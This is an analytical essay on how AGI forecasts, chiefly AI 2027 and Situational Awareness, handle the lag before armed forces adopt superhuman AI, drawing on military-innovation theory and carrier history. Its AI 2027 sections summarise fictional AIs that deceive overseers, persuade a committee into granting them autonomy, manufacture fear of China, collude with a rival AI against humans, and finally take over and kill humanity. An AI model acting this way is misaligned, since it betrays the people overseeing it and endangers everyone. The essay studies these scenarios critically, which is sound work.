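# How AGI Scenario Forecasts Treat the Military Adoption of Superhuman AI

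## How armed forces absorb a new technology, and what AGI scenarios are

An AGI scenario is a dated narrative of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most cognitive work, might arrive and what would follow. The best known is AI 2027, a month-by-month story that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. Such scenarios usually continue past AGI to superhuman AI, which outperforms the best humans at particular tasks, and to superintelligence, which outperforms them at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several also describe what happens to the military balance. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, treats AI 2027 and an earlier essay, *Situational Awareness*, as studies of how rapid progress could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage over other countries.

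The dates come mostly from extrapolation. An author takes a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power used to train the largest models, decides at what level a new ability should appear, and calculates when the trend will reach it. Pruet and colleagues mention economic modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which AGI might need a training run 2,500 times larger than any so far. That would take between five and six years if the largest runs grew fourfold a year, and under three and a half if they grew tenfold. Many authors then add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which brings the later dates closer together. Both the threshold and the strength of the loop are judgements, so two people using the same trend lines can arrive at dates years apart.

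This calculation covers only what a model can do, not whether an artillery brigade has the software or whether its officers trust it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared a force that cannot adopt AI to someone at a feast with a wired jaw. The same paper gives an example of how far military adoption might lag behind research. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, the science would make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. Somebody would still have to build the new sensors and put them in the sea.

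### Five steps from capability to delegation

Suppose a developer builds a model that reads intelligence reports and proposes a ranked list of targets, with a weapon matched to each. Once it does this in tests as well as an experienced staff officer, the *capability* exists. *Fielding* means delivering a working system to military units. Technicians install the model on a classified network and connect it to the intelligence feeds it needs. *Adoption* means that targeting staffs use it routinely, without an engineer's help. *Integration* means that the force changes its doctrine, training, organisation, networks and command, so that it fights differently because of the system. A corps might plan strikes in hours instead of days, with a smaller staff, and rearrange its reconnaissance and ammunition supply to keep up. *Delegation* gives the AI authority to decide or act without human approval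 of each decision, so the model could order strikes on the targets it lists without an officer approving each one. The adoption lag is the time from when the capability exists to when the force can use it in operations at scale.

A US Army pilot shows how easily fielding can be confused with adoption. An account on DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service, describes how the Army's V Corps and its 41st Field Artillery Brigade tried CamoGPT, a generative AI tool, on targeting work during a five-day training cycle. The staff had working software, which is fielding, but five days of trial use falls well short of adoption. The account describes further testing and new doctrine as future work. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* also describes AI's place in the Army's targeting method as "underdeveloped in operational doctrine".

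Delegation need not be the last step in adopting a technology. Warships have long carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and no navy had to redesign itself around an AI commander to use them. The important difference is how much authority is delegated. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, contrasts two cases in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview. In the first, autonomous aircraft fly missions set by humans and fight at machine speed under human supervision. In the second, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific lets an algorithm run a large war, including picking the targets, sensors and shooters.

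For superhuman AI to run a war within months of its invention, armed forces would have to delegate to it on that larger scale. Doing so could speed up adoption, because an AI that plans and commands by itself has less need of a retrained human staff. It would still need weapons and networks that reach them.

### The US military's checklist for change

American planners have a standard list of what must change before a new way of fighting works, called DOTMLPF after the initials of its items. A longer version adds a P for policy. According to the U.S. Army War College's *DOTMLPF*, senior leaders approve a new force design only once planners have addressed the shortfalls under every heading, so the slowest item can hold up all the others.

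| Item | What it covers | For an AI targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The agreed way of fighting | When staffs use the model's list, and who checks it |
| Organisation | How a force groups people and equipment | Size and make-up of the targeting cell |
| Training | Preparing people and units to fight | Practice with the model, including on its errors |
| Materiel | Equipment, spares and supplies | Software, computers and data feeds |
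| Leadership and education | Preparing and guiding those in command | Commanders who know where the model is weak |
| Personnel | Qualified people for the mission | Operators, data engineers and testers |
| Facilities | Bases, installations and plants | Data centres, power and secure rooms |
| Policy | Rules from above the force | Limits on data sharing and on acting without approval |

Software makes it easier to supply materiel in quantity, since a second copy costs almost nothing, but it helps much less with the rest. *Army Doctrine Writers Embrace AI to Speed Knowledge to the Force*, an Army release reprinted by Soldier Systems Daily, describes writing doctrine as work "traditionally measured in years". The Army's doctrine writers now use AI, and a better model could plausibly shorten that work. But their director, Richard Creed, told them that "humans will review every line", as Lawrence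 reported for the news site DefenseScoop, so the time people need to read the drafts still limits how much faster the process can get.

A hurried introductory course on AI could leave a targeting staff worse off than no course, because a little knowledge may increase automation bias, the habit of trusting an algorithm more than its record warrants. For example, someone with this bias might treat a system that is right 80 percent of the time as if it were right 95 percent of the time. Horowitz told Texas National Security Review about a study with Lauren Kahn in which people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little were the most prone to overtrust it, and people who knew more judged it better.

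Armed forces also need machines that can run the software. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) argues that the Pentagon should fix its 1970s mainframes and unconnected service networks before it reorganises around AI. Part of the argument rests on the errors of 2025 models and will soon be out of date, but the network problems will remain even as models improve.

Plummer's historical warning is harder to dismiss. In the 1950s the US Army rebuilt its divisions around tactical nuclear weapons, replacing each division's regiments with five dispersed battle groups. The weapons proved politically unusable, and the battle groups were too small for prolonged combat. Plummer says the episode lasted nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for its actual missions. Although some of the delay in military change is inertia, some of it protects armed forces from this kind of mistake.

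### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* offers a general explanation of why some forces get through such changes and others stall. It covers major military innovations, meaning large changes in how wars are fought rather than new devices. Adopting one requires money and organisational change. The money needed depends chiefly on the cost per unit, and is lower where civilian industry also uses the technology. A country adopts an innovation successfully when it has enough money and enough capacity for change. Innovations that require more of either spread more slowly and to fewer countries.

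A force's capacity for change is hard to measure. According to a critical *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz uses three indicators: how narrowly a force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without a lost war or a change of regime. Forces that have gone longest without either should be the most rigid.

Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* distinguishes the money an innovation requires from the organisational change it requires. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require comparatively little reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet older groups such as the Provisional IRA and ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, Horowitz's explanation is that the organisational change was too great for groups that had already succeeded by other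 means. His theory also holds that expensive innovations favour countries that are already powerful, and that innovations requiring more reorganisation give whoever masters them first a longer lead.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies this to narrow AI and leaves superintelligence out. Software that sorts drone footage threatens nobody's career, so the services accept it easily. AI that manages battles would need new specialities and new routes to promotion, and could lower the standing of the people now in charge. The targeting aid could thus be cheap to adopt and costly to integrate. (Horowitz's own word "adoption" takes in both.)

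### Carrier aviation as a test

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. Hone and Mandeles (1987) point out in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* that in 1919 Britain, Japan and the United States all had to fit new technology into their doctrine while budgets shrank and treaties limited arms. Yet Britain lost its lead. In *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, van Tol (1997) attributes much of this to the transfer of control of its aircraft to the new Royal Air Force. Naval aviators moved with the aircraft, into a service that promoted officers who believed in strategic bombing. The US Navy set up its own Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and a 1925 law reserved command of carriers for aviators, so ambitious officers could fly without hurting their careers. The theory accounts well for who adopts a technology, including the Soviet Union's failure to master carrier warfare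 after decades of trying.

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Navy had seven carriers, trained pilots and years of exercises behind it. It had fielded and adopted the carrier but had not integrated it. The Navy commissioned its first carrier, the Langley, in 1922 as "no more than an experiment," a phrase quoted in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*, and counted the ship as an operational unit by 1926. In a 1929 exercise, the Saratoga launched a surprise strike on the Panama Canal and got through. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) reports that the evaluators dwelt on operational shortcomings and kept thinking in terms of battleships. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King's guidance warned against using carriers for sustained strikes.

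The Navy learned to integrate its carriers in combat. It lost two, the Wasp and the Hornet, in the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942, which also exposed unreliable fighter direction and conflicting launch schedules. King's staff circulated an analysis of the failures in March 1943, and new Pacific Fleet doctrine followed in mid-1943. By early 1944, Task Force 58 was operating carriers in coordinated groups under common procedures. That was 22 years after the Langley entered service and 15 after the Panama exercise, but only a little over two after Pearl Harbor.

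Conservative admirals were not the only cause of the delay. Van Tol notes that naval aircraft in the 1920s could not carry bombs able to sink a large ship, and that treaty limits left the Navy too few carriers to practise using many together. The rapid progress during the war also relied on better radios and radar displays. The Naval War College had used wargames to work out early carrier tactics, but van Tol found no record of it gaming the use of many carriers together in the 1930s. That gap is harder to excuse, because wargames needed no ships. A capable AI could have played thousands of these games, but it is doubtful that anyone would have acted on the results, given how the Navy interpreted the Saratoga's success.

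The theory's main weakness is circularity. The Yale Review of International Studies reviewer objects that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capacity, so one can end up crediting a country with it because the country succeeded. It is easy to explain the Royal Navy's failure in hindsight, but to forecast how quickly the Pentagon will absorb superhuman AI, one would need to measure the Pentagon's capacity beforehand. The three indicators are a rough way to do that.

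### Ding's case for diffusion over being first

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through many industries than by inventing it first or dominating the new industry it creates. The gains arrive late because every user has to reorganize work around the technology, which takes large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemical science, but the United States was better at training mechanical engineers and spreading machine tools, which Ding argues made it the leading economy. *Engines of Power* (2023), which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, applies the argument to armed forces, using electricity as the main case. It argues that the military effects of a general-purpose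 technology are broad, slow to appear and dependent on the civilian economy. If AI is like that, a lead of a few months gives little military advantage.

The atomic bomb is a counterexample. One bomb can alter the balance of power, and using it takes comparatively little skill, so it can have this effect without first spreading through an economy. Scenario authors who describe a decisive lead in effect assume that superhuman AI will be more like the bomb than like electricity, or will soon produce something that is. Pruet and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and economists also disagree about how fast AI will spread among civilian firms.

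Both theories are also hard to apply to superhuman AI, because it might supply some of what they treat as scarce. It might provide much of the trained engineering talent that Ding emphasises and some of the organisational change that Horowitz does. It could do the engineering, draft the doctrine and play the wargames, but it would have a harder time getting ships launched sooner or persuading a service to promote different people. How much of the adoption lag a scenario can fairly leave out depends on how much comes from steps that AI could speed up. Past cases are the best evidence of this, and the questions for each are which steps were slow and whether a more capable AI could have shortened them.

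## The AI 2027 scenario, passage by passage

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each of which helps to build the next. In October 2027 a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which shows signs of working against its makers. The story then splits into two endings. The committee keeps Agent-4 running in the race ending and votes to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Most of the military passages come after this split, and they are short.

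Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. According to the introduction on its website, *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and in technical work on AI. The introduction mentions no specialists in military procurement.

### From the first contract to the President's doubts

In late 2026, the Pentagon signs its first contract with OpenBrain, for cyber operations, data analysis and research. Integration is "slow due to the bureaucracy and DOD procurement process". According to a note, the contract is an other transaction agreement, which avoids most procurement rules, and has a DX rating, which puts it ahead of other orders at suppliers. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose these details to be concrete and are "not at all confident" that a real collaboration would use them. But they judged that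 integration would be slow even with a quick type of contract and the highest priority rating.

In the April 2025 PDF of *AI 2027*, the Pentagon "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain, while on the current website it "quietly but significantly begins scaling up contracting". The website's wording implies that some contracts already exist, which gives the armed forces slightly more time to prepare. Both versions include the same complaint about bureaucracy and the same later military dates in the race ending.

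For most of 2027 the armed forces make little use of the best models. In January only about 250 people are supposed to know what Agent-2 can do, and ten of them are from the Pentagon. In February OpenBrain shows the model to defence officials, who care most about cyberwarfare. Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. China then steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. It is unclear whether Agent-2 takes part. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has already moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a site with no outside connections.

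The Pentagon contract also requires security clearances within two months for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. AI 2027 covers this second bureaucratic delay in one sentence, set in May 2027, in which officials hurry the clearances through and most employees get theirs in time.

By August AI does most of the AI research. Defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwarfare, and the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. The President wonders whether it is completely safe to put the models into military command networks. AI 2027 adds in a note that this "hasn't happened yet", at least with the latest models, although older ones have had trials in data analysis and surveillance. The note is the story's most informative remark about adoption, because it shows that four months before superintelligence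 the US military has got about as far with AI as V Corps had with its five-day trial of CamoGPT.

AI 2027 mentions the 2026 contract once more, in October, when the government amends it to create the oversight committee. By then the government uses the contract mainly to control OpenBrain, and AI 2027 does not say whether the software has reached the troops.

### The race ending

In November 2027, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. The model makes a persuasive case for what it could do with more autonomy, including helping with defence research, carrying out untraceable cyberattacks on China and winning the arms race. The committee is delighted, and OpenBrain grants Agent-5 the autonomy.

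A table of milestones on the *AI 2027* website dates superintelligence to December 2027. That month, senior military leaders gain direct access to Agent-5, with separate copies on secure machines for classified work, and a wider group in the armed forces can use simpler products that it designs. This is fast but fairly believable, because talking to an adviser over a secure video link takes little organisational effort.

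The story then jumps to mid-2028. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises weapons "capable of resisting whatever China can produce within a few months". The few months could be the time until the American weapons arrive, or the time China has to build the weapons they must resist. The generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and "accelerate deployment" of Agent-5 in the armed forces and the arms industry. The word "accelerate" implies that deployment had already begun, presumably during the half-year that the story skips.

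America and China both set up special economic zones, where AI plans the new factories and the government waives red tape. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two sides are "bristling with new weapons", including insect-sized drones that poison infantry, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, and new intercontinental missiles and interceptors to stop them. Neither side uses these weapons in a war, and the two countries agree to end the build-up and replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, which secretly serves the goals of the two it replaces. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and kills the survivors with drones.

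### What the military would use superintelligence for

In a note to the mid-2028 passage, Kokotajlo and colleagues list five military uses and call the list very incomplete:

- **Intelligence.** Agent-5 reads everything the US collects on its enemies, work that now occupies close to a million people, and does it faster, more cheaply and with better conclusions.
- **Command and control.** In every wargame and simulation Agent-5 proves to be by far the best strategist the US has.
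- **Espionage and counterespionage.** It hacks, cultivates sources, runs surveillance and conducts interrogations.
- **Undersea drones.** Perhaps a few thousand of them find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack together and remove the enemy's ability to strike back.
- **Small attack drones.** These fly without a control signal. A few spies smuggle them in and launch swarms at data centres and bases from a few kilometres away.

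Some of these would take longer to adopt than others. Intelligence analysis is the easiest, because the data already exist and the product is a report. The smuggled drones would also require little change in how the regular forces fight, since a handful of agents could use them. The undersea drones are the hardest, because strategic insight alone cannot build thousands of them, get them into the right oceans and keep them supplied and in contact.

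Command and control is the most important item and has the least support. Agent-5's wargame wins show that it is capable, but armed forces do not always act on the results of exercises, as the US Navy's response to the Saratoga's raid on the Panama Canal suggests. A record of winning every game might be harder to ignore than one surprise raid, but AI 2027 does not explain how that record leads to adoption.

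### The implied intervals

In the race ending, the generals decide to speed up deployment and take humans out of the loop about six months after superintelligence. New weapons are in the field sometime in 2029, 13 to 24 months after superintelligence. The earlier part of that range fits better because the two countries also have to negotiate their treaty and replace their chips that year.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
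|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| AI takes a large role in the armed forces | Mid-2028, about 6 months later | By June 2028 in China, no clear date for the US |
| New weapons in the field | 2029, 13 to 24 months later | May 2028, 1 month later |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028, about 12 months later | Projected for mid-2028, about 2 months later |

Other starting points give longer intervals. The mid-2028 decision comes about a year and a half after the first OpenBrain contract, and about ten months after AI 2027 notes that the latest models are not yet in command networks. Both intervals are still short compared with the 22 years the US Navy took to integrate its carriers.

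AI 2027 also puts events in an unusual order. Agent-5 is delegated authority over the military in mid-2028, before the story shows the force receiving any of the new weapons Agent-5 is supposed to command. The scenario never shows adoption by ordinary units or integration.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the AI progress they place in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, so a year's progress might take five years or under three months. They give no such range for the military steps.

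### What takes the place of procurement

AI 2027 never again treats the procurement delay of late 2026 as an obstacle. It mentions bureaucracy once more, in November 2027, as something Agent-5 could help OpenBrain get through by lobbying. After that, AI advice, fear of China and waived rules speed up steps that would otherwise take time.

The AI's advice matters most, because it changes the generals' minds. In an appendix on persuasion, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 lobbied only as well as a typical corporate lobbyist. They intend this as a modest assumption, but it weakens the case for a quick military build-up, because the Pentagon already hears from plenty of capable lobbyists and is still slow. A lobbyist can win a contract or get a rule changed, but somebody still has to connect the system to the network and teach a brigade to use it.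 For the story to work, Agent-5 must be a superb manager as well as a good advocate.

In AI 2027, the urgency comes from fear of China. The AIs partly manufacture that fear, since the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing and the two countries' AIs have agreed to support each other against the humans. Real fear does make armed forces move faster, and wartime programmes are the best evidence for the scenario's pace. But in the scenario the countries are at peace, and the alarm comes mainly from the AI that benefits from it.

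The waived rules apply to the zones where the new factories and laboratories stand. The waivers cover materiel and facilities on the American planners' checklist, but not doctrine, training, organisation or personnel, which lie outside the zones.

Other institutions in the story stay slow. In mid-2028 new medicines still move through the Food and Drug Administration at an "excruciatingly slow" pace, although faster than ever before. According to a note, Congress and the courts cannot stop OpenBrain, partly because they are too slow. AI 2027 evidently does not assume that superintelligence removes institutional delay everywhere. It removes the delay at the Pentagon, which it had singled out as slow in 2026, and gives no reason beyond the arms race.

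Kokotajlo's account of the method may explain this. He told Lawfare that each step was the group's best guess at what would come next, and that AI becomes so important that "everything else just sort of gets steamrolled by it". In such a story, an obstacle that matters in 2026 can disappear by 2028 without anyone having worked out how long it would take to overcome.

AI 2027 estimates how long production would take. It starts from the Second World War, when car factories switched to planes and tanks, and assumes that superintelligent managers would make the conversion about five times faster. The AIs would talk every worker through the job by phone and track every supplier's deliveries. One comparison, taken "with a massive grain of salt", is a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time.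 AI 2027 also allows for real-world testing of new robots, and expects better simulations to reduce it. The factor of five is disputable, but it is an explicit guess with a historical starting point. AI 2027 has no similar estimate of how long a military would need to absorb what the factories make.

Superhuman AI might not have to wait for the military to adapt. An appendix to AI 2027 on power grabs describes armies of drones and robots that AIs design and pilot from OpenBrain's data centres, and that eventually become stronger than the human military. Such a force would need no recruits, staff colleges or promotion boards. It would be built alongside the existing military, so the delay would come from production rather than adoption, and AI 2027 does consider production delays. This is the best defence of the scenario's dates, but it does not cover the deployment of Agent-5 into the existing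 military in mid-2028. A robot army would also still depend for some time on human-run bases, ammunition stocks and communications.

One might also reply that the military dates hardly matter to the plot. In AI 2027, humans probably have their last plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027, well before the new weapons arrive. Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed, so it could wait several extra years for its robots. If so, a realistic adoption lag would postpone the takeover but not prevent it.

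The characters in AI 2027 race because they expect a small lead in AI to turn quickly into a military advantage. Chinese leaders conclude in August 2027 that small differences in AI now "mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow". In October, supporters of Agent-4 argue against a pause because DeepCent is only two months behind. If a lead takes years to become usable military power, a two-month gap matters much less and pausing is less risky. Cyberwarfare is the exception, since it needs few new weapons and little retraining, and officials might expect a quick military advantage even if it never came. Still, by leaving out this delay, the scenario strengthens the case against pausing, and the decision whether to pause determines how the story ends.

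### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a new series of models, Safer-1 to Safer-4, whose reasoning humans can read at first. Superintelligence arrives with Safer-4 in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. Yet a robot army exists by May, at least seven months before the race ending shows new weapons in the field. This is partly because the slowdown ending describes 2028 almost month by month, while the race ending covers the year in a single entry. The build-up also starts before Safer-4. In February, three months before the robot army exists, Safer-3 already beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and both countries announce their special economic zones.

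Cyberwarfare again comes first among the military uses of AI. American attacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow Chinese AI progress by about 25 percent in December 2027 and 40 percent by February 2028. Because the attacks target AI research, they work without any change in how armies or navies fight. AI 2027 gives no figure for the results of any other military use.

In February the President asks Safer-3 for advice, and it sets out three options: doing nothing, racing hard or making a deal with China. The President chooses to race. The stated bottleneck is the physical work of buying and assembling equipment and building and transporting machines. The US makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, and OpenBrain begins buying factories. The projection for mid-year is a million robots a month, but this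 counts every new kind of robot, including vehicles and assembly-line equipment.

By May the zones are running. Most of the robots are for factories and construction, but the Pentagon gets priority access to them, and many of the new machines are drones and missiles. The resulting army is much smaller and much more advanced than human armies. This ending includes no procurement delays, even at the start of the build-up. The arms race leads both sides to trust their AIs more and more, but no scene shows American commanders agreeing to give up authority. In China, the AIs are already part of the military by June.

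The build-up does not last, as the two AIs negotiate a treaty in July and both countries start replacing their chips in August. The only operation the story describes is a bloodless coup in China around 2030, which the AIs have planned for years and carry out with the help of drones. This ending is more hopeful about whether AI will obey humans, but it spends even less time on military hardware.

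### How the authors have moved their dates

The *AI 2027* website now carries dated notes about timing. They mostly concern the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, only faster and more cheaply. The story places its arrival in March 2027. In July 2025 the group reported that updates to its forecast had moved the median a year and a half later, with 2027 still a serious possibility. A November 2025 note explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI when they published, but their medians were somewhat later, because a long tail of late possibilities pulls the median past the most likely year. For example, according to a December 2025 note, Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder in the original forecast, after allowing for factors outside the model. The group also replaced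 a graph of coding progress that it had generated incorrectly.

By July 2026 the group was using a later date for superintelligence in its stories. *AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, describes a world in which superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. That date is not necessarily anyone's median forecast. Kokotajlo still thinks the trends point to superintelligence within a few years, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

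Moving superintelligence from December 2027 to 2030 adds two to three years. If the race ending's intervals stay the same, AI would take a large role in the armed forces in 2030 or 2031, and new weapons would reach the field in 2031 or 2032. The extra years would also give armed forces more time to practice with weaker models and to arrange contracts and networks before superintelligence arrives. So the revised date restores some of the missing adoption time, but only because AI progress is slower.

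### The 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence

*AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a recommendation, whereas the earlier scenario was a forecast. In it, America and China agree to slow down together and delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay "gives society more time to prepare". Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote both scenarios, wants the change to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Preparation mainly means making AI safe, adjusting to its economic effects and preventing a few people or countries from gaining too much power.

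Military advantage is one of the main things Plan A tries to control. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped write the new plan, describes the approach in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. The US and Chinese governments would move AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. The group behind the plan estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The plan assumes that China hides the other 1.5 percent and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this AI would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and give China a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two.

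Economic growth could also restart an arms race. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. The ratio of America's economy to China's would then grow by a factor of 1.25 (2.5/2) each year and about ninefold over ten years, which Alexander thinks would let America crush China easily. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all sides monitor. In *AI 2027*, similar zones are used to speed up the arms build-up.

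The race ending and Plan A differ most over delegation to AI. In the race ending, generals take humans out of the loop about six months after superintelligence, on the advice of an AI that is deceiving them. *Introducing Plan A* has governments spend years researching whether AI systems can be trusted, then hand over control of nuclear missiles around 2040, before superintelligence exists. Human leaders would still make day-to-day policy, but the AI could refuse to launch if one of them attempted a coup.

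## Situational Awareness and other scenarios, and the military functions they give to AI first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024, ten months before AI 2027 came out. Like AI 2027, it predicts superintelligence before the end of the decade and a decisive military advantage for whoever builds it first. Because Aschenbrenner argues for that advantage, while AI 2027 mostly narrates it, his essay makes it easier to see where the argument moves from inventing weapons to having an army that can use them.

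### Aschenbrenner's dates and mechanism

In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, AGI arrives in 2027 and takes over AI research, which leads to superintelligence in 2028. Once a model can do a researcher's job, a developer can run the equivalent of 100 million copies of Alec Radford, a prominent OpenAI researcher. The copies would share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments, so Aschenbrenner expects research to go only perhaps ten times faster.

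One objection is that each advance takes more effort than the last. Aschenbrenner accepts this and answers with rough arithmetic. AI algorithms have been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a hundredfold in four years. Over the same period, the research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If ten times the effort produces a hundredfold improvement, and that improvement lets a lab run a hundred times as much automated research, the process can sustain itself. Aschenbrenner also gives a slower version, in which AI makes research up to twice as fast in 2026 or 2027, at least three times as fast a year later, and at least ten times as fast in 2028 or 2029, when superintelligence arrives.

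Aschenbrenner's argument for rapid progress applies only to AI research. Economists point out that when machines take over most of a job, the remaining tasks limit how fast the whole job gets done. Aschenbrenner thinks they are right about the economy in general, but that AI can automate nearly all of AI research. Elsewhere, people "may well still be getting haircuts normally". Armed forces are more like the rest of the economy, because much of their work happens outside data centres and depends on people who have to learn it. His argument therefore doesn't show that militaries will change quickly.

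*Situational Awareness* nevertheless predicts fast military change. *The Free World Must Prevail*, its chapter on military power, describes billions of superintelligent workers doing weapons research and making a century of progress in under ten years. *The Project*, the chapter on the government's role, predicts that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s and that the country will have to reshape its forces "within a matter of years".

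That puts obsolescence roughly two to five years after superintelligence. AI 2027's race ending has new weapons in the field after 13 to 24 months. Aschenbrenner's longer interval doesn't necessarily mean he expects slower adoption, because he is estimating when existing arsenals become obsolete, not when new weapons are fielded. An arsenal can become obsolete as soon as someone proves a better weapon, long before any unit has one.

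### What the Gulf War comparison leaves out

*Situational Awareness* suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991, which is Aschenbrenner's main evidence. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition had roughly equal numbers at best. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. *Situational Awareness* attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

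The coalition's lead in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights mattered in the Gulf War because its crews already had the equipment, knew how to use it and could get it repaired. A lead in superintelligence, by contrast, is one laboratory's lead over another. The war is good evidence of what happens when a modern force meets an outdated one, but not of how long the modern force took to modernize.

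Aschenbrenner's other comparison has the same gap. He asks the reader to imagine the military technology of the twentieth century arriving within a decade, with tank armies replacing horses and trenches in a couple of years, and supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles following a couple of years later. The US Navy took 22 years to integrate its carriers. At Aschenbrenner's pace, laboratories would complete more than two centuries' worth of research in that time. A navy that slow would have to skip whole generations of weapons or choose weapons that require little reorganisation. Robot armies, which Situational Awareness mentions along with robot factories that keep multiplying, might qualify. But the chapter doesn't explain how a military would choose which generation to buy.

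Aschenbrenner mentions delay once in the chapter, when he concedes that nobody knows "the many frictions that could slow things down", and he doesn't estimate how much delay they would cause. *The Project* discusses delay far more, but there it is the government that is slow to believe in AGI at all. Aschenbrenner bases this on the history of the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter reached the President in 1939, yet Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for research, a US committee ignored a British report for months, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to be just as slow about AGI until around 2026 or 2027, then to become frightened and set up a government project by 2027 or 2028.

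Belief does seem to be part of the problem. An expert whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed said of national security leaders that "we have a visceral belief gap", not an information gap. But Situational Awareness takes its precedent for sudden action from the spring of 2020, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks of the first serious alarm about Covid. Governments can spend money and close schools by order, but they cannot make a brigade proficient at a task within a month by ordering it.

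Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have also done worse than his technical ones. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds his date-specific predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and reports that the political changes he predicted have mostly not happened or have reversed. The deadline for the government project has not yet passed, but military adoption depends on budgets, rivalries between services and promotion boards, which are much more like politics than like a computing trend.

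### The shortcut through hacking and small swarms

*The Free World Must Prevail* makes a second argument, separate from the Gulf War one. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be decisive, because the first superintelligences might be enough even before anyone deploys them widely. They could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with a limited number of drones, or design biological weapons. A small secret unit could do any of this without a retrained army.

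Aschenbrenner hedges this argument with "perhaps" and "plausible", and the hedges are warranted because the argument depends almost entirely on how much damage hacking can do without soldiers to follow it up. He supports the claim that superintelligence wins within years with the Gulf War and a century of new weapons, but gives only three short examples for the claim that it wins within months. The adoption lag is a serious objection to the claim about years and a much weaker one to the claim about months.

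A footnote in the same chapter shows that Aschenbrenner does expect some lag. He writes that a rival would have a limited time to disable the leader's data centres before the leader turned superintelligence into "a sufficient physical advantage", such as missile defences or drone swarms. So although slow adoption makes a pause less risky, it also gives a frightened rival more time to attack before the leader has new weapons to defend its data centres.

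### Five futures from the Centre for Future Generations

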